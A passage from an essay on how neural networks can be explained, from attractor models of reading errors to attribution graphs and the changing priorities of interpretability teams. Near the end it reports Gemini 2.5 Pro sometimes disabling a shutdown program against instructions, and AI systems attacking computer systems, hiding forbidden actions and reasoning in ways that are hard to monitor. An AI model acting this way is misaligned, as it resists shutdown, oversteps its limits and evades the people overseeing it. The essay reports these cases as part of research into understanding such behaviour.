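Relative to unrelated errors, which is the comparison Plaut and Shallice use, all six networks made more visual, semantic and mixed errors than chance can explain. This includes the fully connected network. Only 10.3% of its errors were semantic, less than the 11.8% for random answers, but it also made far fewer unrelated errors. It made 2.1 unrelated errors for every semantic one, compared with 4.4 for random answers.

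The pattern also appeared with a different learning procedure, a new list of 40 words that included abstract ones, and an additional network that turned meanings into pronunciations. It mostly disappeared when the damage was at or after the attractors. In the network with clean-up before the meaning units, damage to the connections entering the meaning units came after the attractors, and the network gave a wrong word only 0.2% of the time. In the network without direct connections between meaning units, similar damage came before the attractors, and the network gave a wrong word 3.7% of the time. The attractor explanation predicts this, since a garbled pattern can become a definite wrong word only if a later attractor cleans it up.

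Plaut and Shallice conclude that attractors are one of four properties that together produce the symptoms. The others are distributed codes for spelling and meaning, learning by gradually reducing error, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones. They don't claim to have shown that all four are necessary. None of their networks lacked attractors altogether, so the evidence for attractors comes from varying the location of the damage.

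A later paper, *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, reports that people without brain damage also make both visual and semantic errors when they try to recognise degraded words, as the network does when its input is degraded. The basin picture explains this well, because a degraded input moves the starting point much as damage does. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) take the result as a sign that normal reading may also involve attractors. However, Plaut and Shallice acknowledge three patients who made semantic errors but no purely visual ones, and call them possibly the strongest challenge to their account. These patients are evidence against the network as a theory of human reading, but not against the attractor explanation of the network's own errors.

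### Connections and populations in the brain

Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about real neurons. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*, Barack and Krakauer (2021) name one side after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between particular neurons. On the Sherringtonian view, neuroscientists should explain thinking the same way. Barack and Krakauer name the other side after John Hopfield, who showed how a network could compute with attractors. On the Hopfieldian view, the state of a whole population of neurons explains thinking. Hopfieldians picture this state as a point moving through a space, as with the 68 meaning units.

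In one experiment, monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and indicate which way most of them are going. A Sherringtonian explanation follows the signal from neurons that respond to motion to neurons in another area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in that second area don't individually add up evidence, though researchers can see the total when they combine the neurons' activity. A Hopfieldian explains the decision by this combined activity.

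Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, but they don't dismiss connections. They compare the two kinds of explanation to two answers about why a window broke. The window broke because a fast, hard ball hit it. The way somebody threw the ball explains its speed, but that explains the explanation. In the same way, they think, population states explain thinking and connections explain the population states. This is a more precise version of Goldsmith's position because it gives connections a definite role.

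One of Barack and Krakauer's arguments is that researchers find the same path through the space whichever neurons they happen to record from. This shows that the description doesn't depend on which neurons are sampled, but not that the path would be the same if the neurons had different connections. A Sherringtonian can also accept everything about the population and still say that the circuit producing its activity is the real explanation. Barack and Krakauer concede that such findings count against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain them by circuits fail.

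### Does an attractor avoid the interactions?

An attractor can't exist without interactions between units, because the weights determine how the units affect one another and therefore where the basins are. Goldsmith doesn't deny this. He describes the building blocks of explanation as "functional properties and dynamics (interactions)", and he quotes Plaut's summary that the units "learned to interact in such a way that" the meanings of words became attractors. So his reply is that modellers can summarise the interactions without listing them.

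The two-unit network shows how useful a summary can be. The rule "the unit that starts higher ends at 1 and the other at 0" describes where the intact network settles from every start except a tie. A person could discover this rule by trying many starts, without seeing the weights. The rule is also correct for other weights, such as 3 from each unit to itself and −2 to the other.

But the rule fails once the connection from X to Y is gone, because X starts higher and still ends at 0. Without the weights, you can only find this out by running the damaged network. A summary is only reliable under the conditions in which somebody has tested it. Plaut and Shallice can generalise about damage because they damaged many networks in many ways.

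A plausible summary can also be wrong about what happens inside the network. In Plaut and Shallice's simulation with abstract words, damage between the letters and the meanings impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones. They thought this was because abstract words, which have fewer features, get less help from the clean-up units and depend more on the direct route from the letters. This suggested that the patterns for abstract words might be better organised by meaning before clean-up takes effect. But when they checked, the patterns for concrete words were consistently better organised. Another check did support their account: concrete words drove the clean-up units close to 0 or 1, whereas abstract words left many of them near 0.5. Both times, they had to look at the hidden units to find out whether their higher-level explanation was right.

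Many networks also have no attractors. A network can settle into one only if activation circulates, as it does through the clean-up loop. In a feed-forward network, such as Green's five-unit network, activation passes once from input to output, so each unit computes its value only once. Modellers who want to explain such a network at a higher level need some other property, and the success of attractors elsewhere doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

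This makes Goldsmith's remark that there is no principled limit look more like a hope than a result. He offers no argument for it, and his best example is a network with a vocabulary of 40 words. Smolensky, a strong supporter of connectionism, had admitted ten years earlier that networks are "quite difficult to analyze" for high-level properties, and computer scientists have since proved that some questions about networks are computationally very hard to answer. Still, Goldsmith's example refutes the idea that nobody can explain how a distributed network produces its behaviour.

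### What many networks share and what one network does

Plaut and Shallice's experiments also answer Green's complaint that details such as the number of units are optional. Plaut and Shallice found out which details were optional by changing them. The original network had 100 hidden units and the fully connected one had 25, yet both made the same kinds of error. Neither number is part of the explanation, just as the steel is not part of the explanation in Green and Vervaeke's bridge example. The errors support an explanation based on the property the networks share.

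However, a shared property can't explain how those networks differ. When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still got 75% of the food words right, but no more than 34% in any other category. The advantage for foods disappeared in a second version that differed only in its random starting weights. When Plaut and Shallice removed 70% of the corresponding connections in their fully connected network, it got 78% of the animals right but only 3% of the body parts.

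Both of Hinton and Shallice's versions had attractors for all 40 words, so the presence of attractors can't explain why only one version preserved the food words. The explanation must involve the shapes of the particular basins and how the lost connections had supported them. Plaut and Shallice say more research is needed to understand these effects. Attractors are a good explanation of why networks of this type confuse "cat" with both "cot" and "dog", but they only begin to explain why this network, with this damage, can still read "ham" but not "leg".

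French and Cleeremans wanted modellers to specify the level at which a model is meant to apply. If their forecast is right, and constraints on function eventually fix a network's design, the gap between general properties and particular networks will narrow. The reading networks give this forecast some support. Hinton and Shallice found more mixed errors than they would expect if visual and semantic errors arose independently. Plaut and Shallice found the same excess in four of their six networks, but not in the fully connected network or the one without direct connections between meaning units. If patients do show the excess, that is a reason to reject those two designs.

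Such constraints would not determine a network's weights or how it fails. Hinton and Shallice's two versions had the same size, layout and learning rule, and both learned all 40 words, but they had different weights and failed differently on the food words. Even if French and Cleeremans were right that function fixes the design, anyone who wanted to know why a particular network fails as it does would still have to study its weights.

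## The view that training can be understood even if the trained network cannot

A large network has millions or billions of weights, so explaining its particular failures looks hopeless if that means studying the weights. Timothy Lillicrap, of the AI company DeepMind, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording largely accepted this in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), but they concluded that the code that defines a network is far easier to understand than the properties that result from running that code, such as what each unit responds to and how the units connect. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network relies on millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of object in many scenes.

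They were mainly interested in brains. They conjectured that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be much simpler than the resulting brains, and they wanted neuroscientists to concentrate on learning and development. Similarly, Green's historian could explain how his 72 hidden units came to predict revolutions, even if he never explained how they do it.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and gases

Lillicrap and Kording hold that understanding something requires a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and nobody could learn much from a list of them all. But three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, so a person can understand how to play perfectly.

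By contrast, nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, though the rules of the game itself are short. Each piece of advice a teacher gives leaves much of good play unexplained. If good play has no short description, then neither does a network that plays well, at least none that accounts for all its moves. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is like Go in this respect, because the network has learned about a complicated world that may have no short description.

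Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network can't be described by a few averages, the way physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. Averages work for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable, and swapping two of them changes nothing that anyone wants to know. A trained network's weights can't be swapped like this because their particular values hold what the network has learned, so you couldn't predict a Go network's next move from its average weight.

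Physics may still be a good model for a theory of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which predicts coarse statistics such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. But they concede that the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. This fits what Lillicrap and Kording said about gases, since the averages describe how learning proceeds but not what the network learned.

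### The argument from incompressibility

The argument has five steps:

1. To understand a system, a person needs a description short enough to grasp.
2. A trained network works well because it has absorbed a great deal of specific information about the world.
3. Nobody can shorten this information without losing some of what the network can do.
4. So the trained network has no short description, and nobody can understand it.
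5. The recipe for training it is short, so people can understand that instead.

The first step is plausible, but a short description isn't always enough for understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), which explains understanding in terms of compression that helps with prediction, considers the objection that a program can compress a text into a .zip file without understanding it. The reply is that the program detects some structure, such as repeated strings, but that this isn't the same as understanding what the text is about. Similarly, running the 100 lines of code on the training images will regenerate the network, but somebody who reads the code won't learn how the network tells a horse from a pig.

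Good evidence supports the second and third steps when the information consists of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge might place it between 1500 and 2025, but picking one of roughly 500 years takes about 9 more bits, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. Estimates of how much a language model can store range from about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion weights has room for about 1.5 billion such dates, and a complete description of what it knows could not be short.

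Skills, however, can become more compact. On reasoning tests, a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. Li tested whether factual knowledge had also become more compact, using obscure questions and 100 models with known release dates. If it had, scores should have risen by 0.0129 a month on Li's scale, after accounting for model size. The measured rise was 0.0013, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the third step is right about facts but doubtful about skills. Seven billion weights are still far too many for anyone to survey, so the shrinkage doesn't show that a skill has a description short enough for a person to follow.

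### Facts and how a network uses them

The fourth step doesn't follow even if the facts are incompressible. Nobody can derive the numbers in a telephone directory from anything shorter, but you can explain how to look somebody up in one sentence. A network might likewise store billions of facts and retrieve them in a simple way.

Some of what a language model computes can be approximated by something much simpler. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined how models recall facts, such as that Carol Jantsch plays the tuba. For some relations, including "plays the instrument", a single linear function, which only takes weighted sums and adds constants, approximates how the model gets from its internal pattern for a person to its pattern for the answer. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators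 in Large Language Models* that a collection of these functions can be compressed much further, because the functions pick out broad properties that several relations share. For example, the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both involve the property "country of".

But the simple account is incomplete. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tested linear functions on facts that the models knew. Each fact scored 1 if the right answer ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. The average score was 0.69 for facts about people but only 0.44 for facts about films.

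The weights themselves also show a partial division between stored material and general skill. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, reasoned that a component of the weights that serves many inputs will matter on average across a large body of text, whereas one that serves a single memorised passage will hardly matter on average. They removed the components that mattered least from three layers of a language model with 7 billion weights, and compared its performance before and after:

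| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model lost nearly all its ability to recite memorised text but hardly any of its ability to reason logically. Surprisingly, its arithmetic also got worse. In one word problem about sheep, it correctly set out to add 20, 80 and 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised its sums, or it may do them with components it uses for little else. Either way, the experiment locates much of the incompressible material but doesn't explain how the remaining weights produce the model's reasoning.

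### Understanding part of a network

The fourth step also assumes that people must understand a network completely or not at all. Plaut and Shallice's reading networks are a counterexample. They learned the meanings of 40 words, which are arbitrary information that nobody can compress, since nothing about the letters of "cat" reveals that a cat has legs. Attractors still explain the kinds of error that these networks make after damage.

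Tic-tac-toe encourages the all-or-nothing assumption because its three rules cover every game. A strong Go player has no rules that do this, but can often explain why one move is better than another, and it would be odd to say that this player doesn't understand Go. Partial understanding may still miss the part that matters. For example, an account could cover 95% of a network's behaviour and miss something dangerous in the other 5%.

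Nobody has shown how much a short account of a large network could cover. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats it as a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such a system. The conjecture could still be true even though facts can't be compressed, because the important behaviour might depend on relatively few of them.

### How well people understand the recipe

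The recipe is short partly because it omits the data. The code for an object recogniser loads a collection of images but doesn't contain them, and the network gets its information about the world from those images. A person can inspect every image and still not be able to say what structure they share. Simon and colleagues therefore want a theory of data as well as a theory of learning.

Reading the training code also doesn't explain why it works. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory of training, but they describe the training and use of large models today as "more alchemy than science". Researchers found most of the methods by trial and error. They generally can't explain why one training procedure beats another, or derive from first principles how quickly error will fall as a network grows. Engineers can, however, now use theory to choose a learning rate on a small network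 and carry it over to a much larger one. So people partly understand both training and trained networks, and the difference in understanding is smaller than the contrast between 100 lines of code and millions of weights suggests.

### The same recipe can produce different networks

Someone who understood the training recipe perfectly still might not know what a particular network will do, because that also depends on the seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Different starting weights changed how Hinton and Shallice's networks failed after damage, but the differences can be much larger, even in undamaged networks.

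In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data was compatible with both rules, although other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 six-layer networks on the same mixture of sentences, changing only the random seed. On new sentences where the rules give different answers, most of the networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so these two groups had learned opposite rules.

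Small changes to the data had large effects too. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion weights, replaced its last layers with random ones and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% multiple-choice material, most of the models scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored about 25% or higher. Their ordinary training error didn't split into groups, so a developer who watched only that number couldn't have told which kind of model they had. A model three times as large didn't split at 10%, which suggests that size can remove some of this variation.

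Looking inside a network can reveal what its training recipe does not determine. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could succeed in training either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they gave different answers for strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order.

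These networks contain attention heads, components that control which earlier symbols the network draws on. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Networks with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones, and checking for such heads improved predictions even for someone who already knew the training settings. But the heads didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of head became better at applying the nesting rule. Finding a head therefore helped predict what a network would do, but didn't give a correct account of how its parts interacted.

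A defender of Lillicrap and Kording could add the seed to the recipe, which would then determine the network exactly. But in general, the only way to find out which network it determines is to run the training. An easy shortcut is unlikely, because Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing as little as one weight early in training sends otherwise identical runs to different solutions. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. Different solutions can still behave alike, so this finding is weaker evidence that behaviour is unpredictable than the opposite grammar rules are.

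The training recipe predicts fairly well how accurate a model will be overall, but poorly what it will do in a given case. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found only two whose accuracy was out of line with others of their size. Yet models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

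This objection only slightly weakens Lillicrap and Kording's advice to neuroscientists, who mostly want to know what brains have in common. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust one particular network.

### What studying training has added

Since 2019, researchers have also used training to explain what is inside the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls one such programme developmental interpretability. Its central claim is that researchers can understand many properties that are hard to analyse in a finished network by following how they develop.

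For example, some of the one-layer bracket networks accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues found that other one-layer networks often behaved this way earlier in training, before they settled on counting. They suggest that the first group also learned the rule early and later suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, the training history explains behaviour that would otherwise look senseless. But the researchers had to examine the intermediate networks to find this out, and could not have learned it from the code alone.

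Other researchers want to control a network's internal structure by choosing its training data. *Patterning* (2026) reports that calculated changes to the data produced predictable changes in the structures that formed. The theory behind this work is less secure than the experiments. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) explains that most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights, whereas ordinary training follows a single path and may not end at the most probable setting.

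Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about understanding trained networks also came partly from the tools of the time. In 2019 they remarked on how little those tools could reveal, and Kording had earlier helped test neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor, with discouraging results. Since 2019, researchers have traced circuits inside large language models.

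## The view that the interactions can be traced

Some researchers who trace circuits accept Lillicrap and Kording's starting point but draw the opposite conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) agree that simple training procedures produce very complicated mechanisms, and they compare this with evolution. The basic principles of evolution are simple, but biologists can't deduce how a kidney works from them, so they still need microscopes. The team's equivalent of a microscope for language models is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one word of the answer.

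Researchers doing such work once had much larger ambitions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers hoped to reverse-engineer a language model's computations, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought this might explain known safety problems and even help people anticipate problems in models not yet built.

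### Two routes to the same answer

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

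The answer "Austin" doesn't show whether the model memorised the sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Labelling the model's features doesn't settle this either, because a model that had memorised the sentence might still have an active Texas feature, since Dallas and Texas so often appear together. The two explanations differ only in whether that feature helps to produce the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues write that finding the building blocks "is not sufficient to understand the model". The best argument that understanding requires knowing the interactions is that two different mechanisms can contain the same parts, with the same labels, and give the same answer, yet behave differently on other prompts. The memorised ending is no help with an unfamiliar question about Oakland, while the two-step method works for any city whose state the model knows.

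### How to make an attribution graph

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Models like Claude contain two main kinds of layer. Ordinary layers of hidden units process the information at each token's position, and attention layers move information between positions. The hidden units are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often attribute this to superposition, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the units can be interpreted.

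In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues avoid the problem by training a replacement for the ordinary layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce what those layers contribute to the model, using features instead of the original hidden units, and only a few of its features are active at any moment. They first tried this on an 18-layer model. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and looking for what those passages have in common.

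The stand-in never matches the original layers exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference. If the original layers produce 0.80 at some point and the stand-in produces 0.74, an error node adds 0.06. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the calculation the features miss.

The researchers also record which earlier tokens each attention head drew on as the original model processed the prompt, and hold those attention patterns fixed. Otherwise one feature could affect another both by passing on information and by changing which tokens the heads draw on. With the patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation times the weight between them, the same rule that gives the influence of one unit on another. This weight combines every route between the two features that doesn't pass through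 a third feature.

In Green's five-unit example, when only A is on, C contributes 0.75 to the sum at the output E, and D contributes 0.32. An attribution graph would show both links, with C responsible for 70% of the total.

A full graph for a language model is too big to read, so the researchers delete the features and links that contribute little to the answer, then group by hand the remaining features that have similar meanings and roles. Pruning takes care, since a smaller contribution may still determine the output. If someone deleted the link from D, the sum at E would fall below the threshold, and the graph would no longer show why the output was 1.

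The finished graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They fix the labels and groups before looking at the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt shows two chains that meet. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital city. This group and the "Texas" group both activate "say Austin". The model also reaches "Austin" by a shortcut that skips the intermediate step, so it uses both reasoning and memory.

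The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

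For the most revealing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model relying only on a memorised sentence about Dallas should have kept answering "Austin". Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of random networks, and they want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The swap does this because the two explanations predict different words.

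The earlier experiments show that the model needs the "say a capital" group in order to name a capital at all. This is evidence against a possible objection, that the California features simply push the model towards words to do with California, including "Sacramento". The researchers also tried swapping in features for places that are not US states, and some of these had to be made much stronger before the answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. The more researchers have to strengthen a feature, the less they can learn from the result about what the model does without intervention.

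The resulting explanation is that the model finds the state and then the state's capital. Goldsmith could fairly call this a higher-level property, since it doesn't mention any particular unit. But the researchers had to examine the interactions to learn that this description was true of the model, just as Plaut and Shallice had to look at their hidden units to check their account of abstract words.

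### A rhyme planned in advance

The Dallas result confirmed what many people would have guessed, but another experiment went against the researchers' expectations. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Because the model writes one token at a time, they had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for one that rhymed and made sense.

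The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers suppressed these two features and switched on one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This changed the probability of the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

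Someone who inspected only the features active at the end of the line would have missed the plan. The result also eases the worry that researchers find only what they are looking for. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the stand-in lacks features for some of the words it plans.

### What the graphs leave out

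Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The team therefore presents the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap. The graph doesn't explain why, at the end of the sentence, the model draws on the token "Dallas" and not on "Fact". If the interesting part of a calculation is how the model selects which tokens to attend to, the graph will miss it. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add this information to the graphs, so the gap is more a limitation of the method's first version than a permanent barrier.

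A graph also covers only one prompt, which matters more than it may seem. Take the network for exclusive or, in which the hidden unit H keeps the output off when both inputs are on. Here are the direct effects on the output for two different inputs:

| Inputs switched on | From first input | From second input | From H | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

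In the first row, H is inactive, so an attribution graph would contain a single link, from the first input to the output. The graph is correct for that row, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly predict the output when the second input is on. Finding the general rule requires comparing graphs for different inputs. Two or three graphs are enough here, but nobody knows how many it would take for a language model.

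The stand-in may also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original network's. Green's network copies A to the output through C and D. A stand-in with one direct link from A to the output would match the network on every input but leave out C and D. Lindsey and colleagues call this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness.

Experiments on the original model can expose such mistakes, but some of the agreement between their results and the graph is uninformative. When the researchers change some features, they hold the activations before a chosen layer at values set by the change, so the results up to that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure does not guarantee. By that standard, the change of answer to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the weakening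 of the "Texas" features.

### Networks built to be traced

Much of the difficulty in tracing interactions comes from studying networks that nobody designed to be readable. In November 2025, *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* described small language models that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had designed to be readable. They trained the models on computer code and forced almost all of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need.

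One task was to close quoted text in Python code, which requires the same kind of quotation mark at both ends. The circuit is small enough to describe completely. One hidden unit detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head then uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The circuit could still do the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

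The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to reach the same ability. Making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Using a larger model improved this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their networks interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. An ordinary model with 7 billion weights has at least 70 times as many.

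The experiment shows that a network can learn a task by itself and still have interactions that a person can follow from beginning to end. Green's LOGINET2 had made learning and legibility seem at odds. But like the localist networks of Grainger and Jacobs, weight sparsity mainly helps people who haven't built their network yet. Gao and colleagues had only early results on using sparse models to explain existing ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a few weeks later, acknowledged progress on models designed to be interpretable but reported no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

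### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In that post, from 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. One technical reason it gave was that methods that break activations into features, as Anthropic's stand-in does, leave a substantial error that "shows no signs of going away". Another was that a single feature may be spread over several layers.

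Another obstacle is self-repair, in which some parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables others. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 1 only if the first component is disabled. Disabling the first component leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher might conclude that it has no effect, even though it had been adding the 1 until then. The same problem affects Green's unit 123. Removing the unit can show that the network works without it, but not that the unit had no effect before.

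The behaviour that people most want to explain has also become more complicated. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning, use other programs and act over many steps. A model generates each token in a separate calculation, with some randomness, and each token affects all the later ones. An attribution graph explains one token. If a model writes 10,000 tokens before it does something alarming, the explanation may lie in how those 10,000 calculations combine.

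The team also argues that useful explanations often don't need the internal mechanism. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it received a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions had asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They then changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, and the model always complied.

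The experiment is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour, and it didn't require tracing any connections. But it explains the behaviour only at the level of the task. It doesn't show how the model weighed the two instructions or why it sometimes favoured one and sometimes the other.

A second example comes closer to Goldsmith's position. Researchers whom the team supervised studied what a language model learns when its developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the model it came from, token by token, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the original model could continue quite well. They then had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back.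 This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Much of what the model learned in training was apparently when to use an ability it already had, and the researchers could reach this conclusion without knowing how either model's units produced that ability.

### Too slow, not impossible

The DeepMind team says in its post that it can't rule out reaching a complete account "with time and investment", and it doesn't think everyone should stop trying. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's view more dramatically, saying that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead" because the barriers were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy AI systems as capable as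 people.

This is a judgement about speed and usefulness, and it depends on the team's goals. The team's priority is for very powerful AI to turn out well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It accepts in the post that some of its framework matters less to someone whose goal is scientific understanding. The post therefore gives such a person little reason to think that the interactions cannot be traced, though its technical complaints are a good reason to expect slow progress.

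In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a traditional hope that reverse-engineering a whole model would let someone say for certain that it contained no deception. Partial explanations can't give that certainty, because although the Dallas graph can show that a two-step mechanism is present, a collection of such graphs can't show that some other mechanism is absent. Nanda thinks interpretability can still help in many less absolute ways, such as finding out whether a model that did something suspicious was malicious or merely confused.

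The team still studies the insides of models and recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can produce them easily. But it no longer measures progress by how closely a stand-in reproduces the original model. It prefers concrete tests, such as whether researchers can discover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, announced its own shift a year later, on 3 December 2026. The team now puts more effort into work that will help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to several developments, including a growing need for interpretability in current safety work.

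Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and people need to know why. Written reasoning, which was very useful to DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also becoming a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model does more of its thinking internally, people need to examine its internals to understand it.

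The two teams moved in a similar direction for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's post stresses how much researchers can learn without looking inside a model, while Lindsey's update stresses that learning this way is getting harder. Neither reason requires finding all the interactions. A partial account of them may be enough to explain a single action, such as why a model attacked a particular computer.

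Lindsey also describes new research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which fits McClamrock's view that researchers have to discover how many levels a system has. Some of this work doesn't analyze circuits at all. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a model trained to translate activations directly into text.

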